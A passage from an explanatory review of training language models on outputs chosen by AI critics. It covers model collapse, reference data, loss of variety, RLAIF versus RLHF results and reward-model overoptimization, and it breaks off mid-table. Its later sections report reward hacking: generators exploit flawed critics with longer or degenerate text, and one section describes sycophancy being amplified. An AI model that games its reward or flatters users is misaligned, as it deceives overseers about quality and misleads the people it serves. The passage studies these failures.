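Developers can hold the generator back by mixing reference data into every round. If α is their share of the training set, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × pₜ(x) × H(x)

Suppose the reference data come from the starting generator's own distribution. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then stays above its starting value in every later round, so the critic still gets some of what it prefers. They also limit how far the generator can move. With λ for the ratio of selected data to reference data, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

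−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

provided that λ is below 1/(K − 1). The limit exists because selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K per round, while the reference data dilute the result each time. If the dilution is strong enough, the growth stops.

The condition requires reference data to make up more than 75% of the training set with K = 4, and almost 97% with K = 32. At K = 4 and a reference share of five sixths, the divergence can't exceed 0.92 nats. In ReST's translation experiment, human translations made up only about 1% of the pool, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The condition is only sufficient, so a loop that fails it may still behave well.

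Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that under the same condition the generator settles on a single final distribution, whatever its starting point. What happens at finite K with less reference data remains an open question. For very large K they need much less. If the starting generator could already produce the top-scoring outputs, any share of reference data above zero is enough, and the final distribution is

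p(x) = α × p_ref(x) / [1 − (1 − α) × e^(r(x)) / c]

where c is the final average of e^r. High-scoring outputs have a smaller denominator and so end up above their reference probability, but no output with a reference probability above zero disappears.

With half reference data, the three-answer example becomes:

| Round | Critic's mean | Human mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
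| 2 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.46 |
| Limit | 1.14 | 0.42 |

With reference data, later rounds do much less damage. The human mean ends at 0.42 instead of 0.30, and the final KL divergence is 0.35 nats, compared with 2.30 for a generator that only produces C. But the early gain is also smaller, with a human mean of 0.50 after one round instead of 0.56. Both effects occur because reference data slow all movement towards the critic's preferences, helpful or not.

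In this example, the best long-run human mean is 0.45, reached with about 75% reference data. Stopping after one round with no reference data does better, at 0.56, because the critic is right about A and wrong only about C, so filtering helps at first and does harm later. The developer would need a gold score to know when to stop.

Wei and Zhang's experiments also show that reference data can't replace a good critic, because it can only pull a generator towards the reference. When they mixed real images with maliciously selected ones, the generator's class proportions moved back towards those of the real images, but not towards what users preferred.

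Reference data also make the result more stable. Zhao and colleagues prove that without them, small changes to the scores can completely change the final distribution. If two answers score 2.00 and 2.01, the second eventually ends up with all the probability, however slowly. If its score were 0.02 lower, the first would end up with all of it instead. With enough reference data, a small change in the scores changes the final distribution only slightly. This matters for a reward model because retraining it on a new sample of the same raters' choices would shift its scores a little.

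### More than one critic or generator

Selecting outputs with a single fixed score drives the generator towards a single kind of output. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied selection with two scores, where each selection uses the first score with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If the outputs rated highest under each score are sufficiently different, the generator settles on a mixture of the two groups. The lower each group is rated under the other group's score, the closer the first group's share comes to q.

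An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested this with scores that each favoured a different class. Variety was measured by the entropy of the class proportions, which is zero if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The entropy ended at 0.032 with one preference, 1.098 with two equally frequent preferences, and 1.687 with five.

The balance between the two preferences mattered more than the theory suggests. When one preference made 30% of the selections, entropy was only 0.036. A clean 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the generator had almost stopped producing the outputs that the less frequent preference favored. At 40%, entropy was 0.791. Falahati and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, with two competing targets for text length. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

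This protection depends on alternating between the scores. Developers often combine several criteria into one weighted sum instead, and the theory for a single critic applies to that sum because it is a single score.

Disagreement between human raters can also affect which outputs the loop favours. In Zhao and colleagues' large-K formula, the strength of an output is the average of e^r across raters, where r is a rater's score. Suppose every rater gives one answer a 1, while half give another answer a 2 and the rest give it a 0. Both answers have an average score of 1, but the average of e^r is 2.72 for the first and 4.19 for the second, so repeated selection would favour the divisive answer.

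Generators also learn from one another, through distillation or through generated text and images on the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two generators that train partly on each other's outputs. With enough real data in both training sets, the pair settles into a stable state. Even then, selecting more of one generator's training data by its users' preferences can make its outputs fit those preferences less well. The change in the first generator alters the second, whose outputs return to the first as training data, and this feedback can outweigh the direct benefit of the selection.

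In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one generator's simulated users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each training set was half real images and half selected ones. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 in the first generator's training set. This improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator. In a setting with a larger share, its score fell. The researchers gave the two groups of users opposite tastes, so the experiment shows that such a drop can occur, but not how common it is.

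### Regressions behind rising accuracy

The theory predicts a loss of variety even when the critic is right. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested language models for such losses. As in ReST-EM, their critic checked only final answers, so it could miss faulty reasoning but couldn't reward a wrong answer for its style. In the first of five rounds, they fine-tuned each model on the supplied solutions. In the other four, the model wrote 50 solutions per problem and trained on them by fine-tuning on the correct ones, by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or by alternating between the two methods.

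Accuracy rose with all three methods. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.8% on GSM8K after the first round. Its best later results were 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it started at 13.9%, and its best results ranged from 15.3% to 17.6%. Across the models and datasets, accuracy tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

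Wu and colleagues then used Mistral-7B to examine the source of the gains. They collected the test problems that a later model solved but the first-round model did not when each gave its single most likely answer. They then drew up to 64 random samples per problem from the first-round model. As the number of samples grew, it solved nearly all of these problems at least once. Further training had therefore mostly made correct answers more likely, and had added few that the first-round model could not already produce. This matches the theoretical prediction for a loop that can only reweight existing outputs.

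The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. One of the four datasets, CommonsenseQA, has five options per question, so random guessing would almost always find the right answer within 64 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely on mathematics problems, though a correct final answer can still follow from bad reasoning. Even for mathematics, five rounds of training with small models do not establish a limit on what longer training can teach. A user who sees only one answer also benefits when a model that found the correct solution once in fifty attempts starts to give it most of the time.

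The loss of variety was more consistent. Wu and colleagues measured the proportion of distinct word sequences across 50 solutions per problem, the difference in meaning between solutions, and, for GSM8K, the proportion of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds with every training method, for both correct and incorrect solutions. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning did. Less variety among incorrect solutions may do no harm, but fewer distinct correct solutions leave later rounds with less to select from, as happened to RAFT in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

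Wu and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the alternating method reduced overall accuracy on the new problems, while DPO increased it. They then measured the gap between easy and hard problems:

(accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1

This gap widened with all three methods, including DPO. The researchers concluded that DPO's gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, but the gap alone can't establish that, because it can widen even when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 60% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the gap would widen from 0.80 to 0.82. The wider gap does show that the benefits were uneven, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

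Wu and colleagues call the combination of higher accuracy and declines elsewhere "self-improvement reversal". Their results concern problems with known answers and include no human ratings. Still, they show that a training loop can narrow a model's outputs even when the critic does not have poor preferences.

### Training on outputs without selection

Some of the change in a loop might come simply from training a model on its own text. In theory, this has no effect if the generator is fitted exactly, because with K = 1 there is no choice to make and H equals 1 for every output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

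Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples. Each model then generated training data for the next. In the two main experiments, on chat answers and on free-form documents, no critic chose among the outputs. Every cycle started from the original model, as in ReST-EM, so a trait could be passed on only through the generated text. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, on a scale of 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model trained to have it.

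The traits mostly persisted or decayed. Only 12 of the 270 document-training trials showed amplification, and small changes to the set-up often removed it. Superstitious optimism in chat answers grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated the successful run ten times with the same first model but different random seeds, the growth never recurred. For sycophancy, growth recurred in five of ten repeats. Larger training sets tended to preserve a trait, in some cases for 20 cycles, without strengthening it.

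Most of the decay probably comes from imperfect copying, since a fresh model trained on a few dozen examples will miss some of what its predecessor did. Selection can overcome these losses by pushing in the same direction every time. The results are therefore consistent with Ferbach and colleagues' theory, and they suggest that selection causes most of the systematic drift in loops with a critic.

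A third experiment, by Roe and colleagues, did include a preference. It used DPO with an answer from the latest model as the preferred output and one from the original model as the rejected output. Every pair rewarded the model for moving further from the original, though no critic judged individual answers. When training continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and in that case the growth stopped after the second cycle.

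The theory of selected fine-tuning doesn't cover this difference. If a generator fitted its training data exactly, its starting weights wouldn't matter. Real training changes a model only to a limited extent, so the changes accumulate when each round continues from the last model. In the DPO experiment, restarting also reset the model that DPO uses as its anchor to the original, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the anchor.

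Amplification usually made the text noticeably worse. In one fine-tuning run, the optimistic model eventually answered mostly with strings of lucky emojis. Continued DPO did less damage. The judge's coherence scores often stayed high while the trait grew, although in the example that Roe and colleagues examined most closely, sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. The variety of possible continuations increased at first and fell only in runs where coherence broke down. A developer watching only for repetitive or incoherent text could therefore miss a trait that was steadily strengthening.

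The tests used small training sets, models from two families and only 12 questions per trait, so they are weak evidence of how large these effects are in large commercial systems. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a likely candidate for amplification in those systems because users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them, in which case the human ratings themselves would steadily favor sycophancy.

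## The view that selection by a critic gives people what they prefer

In the theory of repeated selection, human ratings rise with the critic's score as long as the two are positively correlated among the generator's current outputs. Supporters of automated critics think this condition is easy to meet. They accept that critics make many mistakes, but argue that if a critic sorts a model's own answers better than chance, training on its choices over thousands of prompts will move the model towards answers people like. Several experiments from 2022 to 2024, in which people rated the trained models, give some support to this view.

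### Why a rough critic might be enough

Judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on training its chat models, makes this argument about human annotators. A model that imitates human-written answers is limited by the skill of the best writers, and it also learns from the careless ones. Comparisons avoid this limit because a person who could not have written either of two answers may still see which is better. Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written answers with samples from an early version of the model and found that the samples were often as good. They concluded that annotators could spend more time comparing answers and less time writing them.

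A loop with an automated critic works only if the same is true of language models. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this by using one version of Google's PaLM 2 as both critic and starting generator. The critic scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and honesty, and reinforcement learning trained the generator on those scores. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time, so the model's scores must have contained information about quality that its answers did not yet reflect. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses a similar arrangement over several rounds.

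The critic doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose it chooses between two answers, and people value the better one g points more. A random choice finds the better answer half the time. A critic that finds it with probability q improves on a random choice by an average of

(q − 1/2) × g

which is positive whenever q is above one half. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of helpfulness test pairs, but it was more reliable where the difference was large. It agreed on 80.7% of the pairs in which annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, 67.5% of those marked better, 60.9% of those marked slightly better, and 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure. If these four groups were equally common, with gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the reward model would achieve 46% of a perfect critic's gain. With the same average accuracy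 in every group, it would achieve only 32%.

Fine-tuning averages over many such choices, so random errors largely cancel out. But the formula covers only a single round. Once the clearly worse answers are gone, both g and q are likely to fall, and q may drop below one half.

Automated critics are also cheap and consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. Their pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%). A thousand simulated judgments cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones. A single judgment differed from the majority of three others from the same source about 35% of the time for people and 10% for GPT-4 with a single prompt. This consistency lets a developer train on fewer labels, but it doesn't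 reduce bias.

### AI labels compared with human labels

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which a language model used to judge which of two responses was less harmful. The critic was a reward model trained on 182,831 of these AI judgments and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. They then trained the generator against this critic in one continuous run of reinforcement learning, keeping the critic fixed.

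Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better response at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 saved versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which measure relative strength from many pairwise results. The crowdworkers rated the model trained with AI labels as more harmless than both its supervised starting model and models trained only with human labels.

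Part of that advantage may come from a change in the instructions. For these comparisons, crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasiveness. The critic trained on those labels had therefore learned a different standard from the one the new raters applied. Bai and colleagues suspect that this explains why the harmlessness ratings of one model trained with human labels fell late in training. They also found that models trained too long with AI labels could become overly harsh or tell most users who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

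Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two sets of small PaLM 2 models in the same way, except that one set's reward models learned from human choices and the other's from the choices of a larger PaLM 2 model. Both sets started from the same supervised model, which served as the baseline. Three people ranked each group of responses, for about 2,000 groups in total. The trained models' summaries averaged more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length.

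| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

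Length accounts for more than half of the advantage in summarisation but little of it in dialogue. In both tasks, AI labels worked about as well as human ones. In a third task, people judged 64% of the baseline's responses to risky prompts harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels.

A much weaker critic still helped. When the small PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, it agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. In 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries, so they averaged its judgments over both orders, which cancelled much of this bias. People preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. This is good evidence that a critic can be wrong about many pairs and still improve a model.

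But the win rates are weak evidence of how long the improvement continues. Each result comes from a single training run, from which Lee and colleagues took four saved versions with high rewards. They asked a language model to compare these with the baseline, read about a dozen examples, and picked the best version. The human ratings therefore apply only to a carefully chosen stopping point in each run. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

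Both experiments used reward models trained on the outputs of an early generator. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need such a reward model. As Winata and colleagues describe it, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, an LLM judge picks one, and the model trains on the pair with the DPO loss. The judge always compares current outputs, so there is no reward model to go out of date, but the judge's own biases stay the same throughout training.

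Lee and colleagues found some evidence from human raters for this kind of direct judging. They trained one summariser on scores that the small PaLM 2 model gave during training, and another on scores from a reward model that had learned from the same PaLM 2 model's labels. People preferred the first summariser 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. It may have done better because PaLM 2 judged its current outputs, or because a reward model loses information when it is trained to imitate a judge.

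### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta came closer to repeated selection with Llama 2-Chat, training five successive versions. Each round worked much like a round of RAFT. The latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and the best reward model available chose among them. For later versions, Meta added PPO after this step.

The critic was a pair of reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta trained them partly on public data and partly on its own collection of human comparisons, which grew to more than 1.4 million. New comparisons were added every week, and annotators judged outputs from the latest models before each new round. Because the critic was regularly updated, any success doesn't show that a fixed one would have done as well.

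For the final human evaluation, three raters compared the 70B Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT on each of about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The two models were about equally good, but we can't tell from this evaluation which rounds of training helped, because it tested only the final model.

The published measurements of progress from version to version come from automated judges, Meta's own reward models and GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version had a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT. With human judges, the win rate was about 52%, counting ties as half a win. This gap is only weak evidence that GPT-4 rated the model more favorably than people did, because the two comparisons used different prompts and may have treated ties differently.

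After each round, Meta checked for regressions by including answers from both the new model and its predecessor in the next batch of human annotation. With enough prompts, direct comparisons of these answers would show whether people preferred each version to the last.

Researchers found one regression by reading the outputs. Version 3, which was trained only on samples from version 2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, even though the models were improving overall. A single average score, whether from people or a critic, could easily have hidden this. In later rounds, the researchers added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training set, and *Llama 2* reports that this largely solved the problem.

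### What people thought of one round of selection

Dubois and colleagues tested expert iteration, which is essentially one round of RAFT. They used LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning as the generator and trained the reward model on human comparisons for 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers then compared each trained model with OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
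|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 1.4-point gain from expert iteration is well within the noise, so people showed no clear preference for the trained model over the starting one. They did prefer the answers that the same kind of critic selected from the starting model's samples, which won 6.4 points more often than single samples. The critic picked better answers here, but fine-tuning kept little of that improvement. PPO did better with the same human comparisons, so expert iteration's weak result may be due more to the training method than to the critic.

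AI labels also helped, though less than human ones. A PPO model whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's choices won 50% of human comparisons, an improvement about half as large as the one from human labels. With labels from the full pool of simulated annotators, which included deliberate random errors, the win rate was 43%. As with Llama 2-Chat, some of the gains may come from length. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and the average answer grew from 278 characters for the starting model to 570 for best-of-16.

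Supporters of automated critics often cite a different result from *AlpacaFarm*. The researchers ranked methods twice, once using simulated annotators for both training and testing, and once using people for both. The two rankings closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.94 without the models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves.

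This supports the use of AI judges to choose between methods, but it is a weak test of whether they can detect progress between rounds. The systems compared had human win rates from 6.5% to 69.8%, and such different systems are much easier to rank than two neighbouring versions of one model. The simulated annotators got the order of one close pair wrong. In human judgments, the model with 10,000 supervised examples had a win rate of 44.3% against Davinci003 and the one with 52,000 had 40.7%, but the simulated annotators gave them 36.7% and 39.2%. Dubois and colleagues also saw human win rates fall when they pushed the reward model's score too high, a problem central to the opposing view.

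### Judges that took no part in training

These human ratings all date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are weak by 2026 standards. A recent experiment used much stronger judges, but no human raters. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer open-ended prompts and to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates between reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and accurate predictions, and fine-tuning on GPT-5.4's actual scores. The fine-tuning trains only the predictions, so the answers improve through reinforcement learning, not by imitating selected outputs.

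After 15 cycles on 160 prompts, the researchers had two other models score the answers. The table gives the change in average quality from the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test prompts | GPT-5.4 (used in training) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +0.060 | +0.024 | +0.036 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.004 | +0.023 | +0.015 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.027 |
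| WildBench | +0.007 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

Under the other judges, the gains were smaller on HelpSteer2 but larger on the other three sets. If the model had only learned GPT-5.4's quirks, the gains should have shrunk or disappeared. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that language models in general rate the trained model's outputs more highly.

It is weaker evidence about people, because language models from different companies may share the same biases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a simple formula for the resulting error. Let b be the amount by which the training critic overrates an output, and let λ be the share of that bias that a second judge also has. Then, on average,

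gain according to the second judge = true gain + λ × (rise in b)

Suppose that training raises the critic's score by 1.0, of which 0.4 is real improvement and 0.6 is bias. If a second judge shares half of that bias (λ = 0.5), its score would rise by 0.7. The gain would seem independently confirmed, though almost half of it would be due to bias. Adding a third judge with similar preferences wouldn't help. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the critic's, such as a panel of experts or, for some tasks, a program that checks the answer.

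Shared errors do occur. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which the share of outputs passed by a model's own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden check stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure transfer between judges, not agreement with people. They ran each training condition only once, so the small differences in the table could partly reflect chance.

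### Whether each further round helps

Most of these studies compare a trained model with one that had no training against a critic. A win shows that some of the training helped, but the last part may have added nothing or done harm. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the second round lowered the average human value but left it above its starting point. Raters would probably still prefer the second-round model to the starting model, and a study that reported only this comparison would make both rounds look successful.

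A rising score from the critic isn't enough to show that people prefer the results. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that accepts a new version whenever its noisy score beats the current best. If the loop tries 99 new versions and none is really better than the original, it will accept about four of them on average. With normally distributed noise, the final score will exceed the starting score by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise. A fresh test, with errors unrelated to the first, would on average show no gain.

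Evidence about separate rounds is still uncommon. Chen and colleagues examined how researchers test systems that they describe as recursively self-improving, meaning that the improvements a system keeps should help it improve further. They searched the preprint server arXiv up to October 17, 2026 and found 90 studies that used this label for their own systems. Of these, 39 (43%) tested the system across rounds or at intermediate points with something other than the scores that guided development. Only 10 (11%) reported both kinds of score for the same rounds, which readers need in order to see whether the two diverge. Even among the 45 studies that claimed gains building up over time, only 7 reported both.

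Human ratings were even scarcer. Most of the 90 studies covered tasks such as programming, where a test can check the result and human raters may add little. The other 25 included open-ended outputs. Of these, one used only human graders, four used only language models, fifteen used a mixture of methods, sometimes including a user study, and five had no separate test. These figures are rough and cover only part of the field, because the search missed similar work that doesn't use the label and an AI assistant classified most of the studies.

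Some of the studies found that later rounds made performance worse. Chen and colleagues list 24 studies in which gains on the development score carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. In seven, gains on the separate test reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in new runs. One system, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third round cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

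## The view that late gains please the critic and not people

Supporters of this view accept that the first rounds usually help. They argue that a critic is accurate only on outputs like those in its training data, and that selection keeps moving the generator away from such outputs. Once the plainly bad outputs are gone, the critic overrates a growing share of the top-scoring ones, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. This happens even when the training procedure works as intended, because selecting for high scores favors outputs the critic overrates as well as good writing.

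### Summaries that people came to dislike

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with human raters. They trained several summarisers with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the supervised model than others. Raters compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

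One of these summarisers ended up 250 nats from its starting point. It began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they followed much the same pattern. They described someone as stubborn, mentioned negative effects on several areas of life, and ended with a misspelled plea for help.

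The reward model's training data help to explain this. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 human comparisons included a summary from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and that model had moved just 1.8 nats from its supervised starting point. No other source of summaries had moved more than 3.2 nats, so the training data contained no human judgments of text like the summaries the reward model was now scoring.

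The researchers tested a later reward model of the same size by adding "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The model preferred the version with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time. The pleas for help could be an extreme result of the same preference.

These results show that a decline can happen, but the final summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues chose had moved only 14 to 18 nats, and people liked their summaries. There is some evidence that the critic was less accurate even on these summaries. The larger reward model agreed with individual raters on 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the final one. However, the raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so the pairs may have become harder to judge.

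### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in much more detail. Their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, marked the answer it scored higher as better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

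Each small model then served as the critic for a generator that had learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. The researchers optimized against the critic using best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 60,000, and PPO without a KL penalty. They tracked both the critic's score and the gold score throughout.

The critic's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and set the starting gold score to zero. The gold score then followed one of two curves:

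best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and lower peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

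The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That gives d = α/(2β) and a gold score of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
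| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples already give 90% of the possible gain. The gold score would return to zero only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, so a single pass of best-of-n is unlikely to do that much damage. Training can move the model much further, because each update starts from the last. In the PPO runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

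For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at β × d, where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.79.

A larger critic has this kind of effect. In the PPO experiments, α was about the same for critics of all sizes, while β fell steadily as they grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, critics of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

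The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the critic, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the critic can't explain a fall. Suppose the critic's score is an output's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with a given score, the average quality then rises with the score at the rate

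variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variance in the quality of the generator's outputs equals the noise variance, half of any increase in score is a real gain in quality. If it falls to a quarter of the noise variance, only a fifth is. Quality then improves more slowly, but it never falls as the score rises.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different kind of error, in which a pattern in the critic's training data does not hold elsewhere. If longer answers were always better in that data, the critic may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. Small critics seem to learn more of these unreliable patterns, which would explain why β is larger for them.

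In one of their examples, they asked the generator what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a very small critic to choose among its answers. From ten answers, the critic chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. But from 30,000 answers, the critic chose a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

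Results for single questions are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The example also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole answer above the correct one. Because a gold model can share the critic's errors, Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, in which people did the judging, remains important even though it covers fewer stages of training.

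### What later measurements added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, win rates followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

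Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They start from the fact that M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M outputs. Even a perfect reading of the comparisons can therefore do no better than pick the best of those outputs that suit the current prompt. If quality is normally distributed, the gain over the starting generator can't exceed

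σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of outputs that suit a given prompt. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and plenty of KL, 100,000 comparisons give a limit of 3.90 and a million give 4.45. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 14%.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons (M) grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest critic, √(log M) fitted hardly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M (0.571). The pattern also held when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels.

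The theory suggests increasing K in step with log(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement. A second round of best-of-16 adds 2.7 nats, which would require about fifteen times as many comparisons. The rule is a rough guide at best, because Aouad and colleagues have not tested it with human preferences or by training a generator.

### Length

The best-documented mistake of automated critics is rewarding length. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model and a second group of people both picked the improved version about 89% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, people picked the improved version 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

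In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how this kind of bias affects training. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human choices between long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the critic's scores before and after training within each group, so any remaining gain couldn't come from longer answers alone.

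They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target. The last two columns show how often simulated annotators preferred each trained model to the starting one.

| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of score gain left at similar length | Win rate, learned critic | Win rate, length-only reward |
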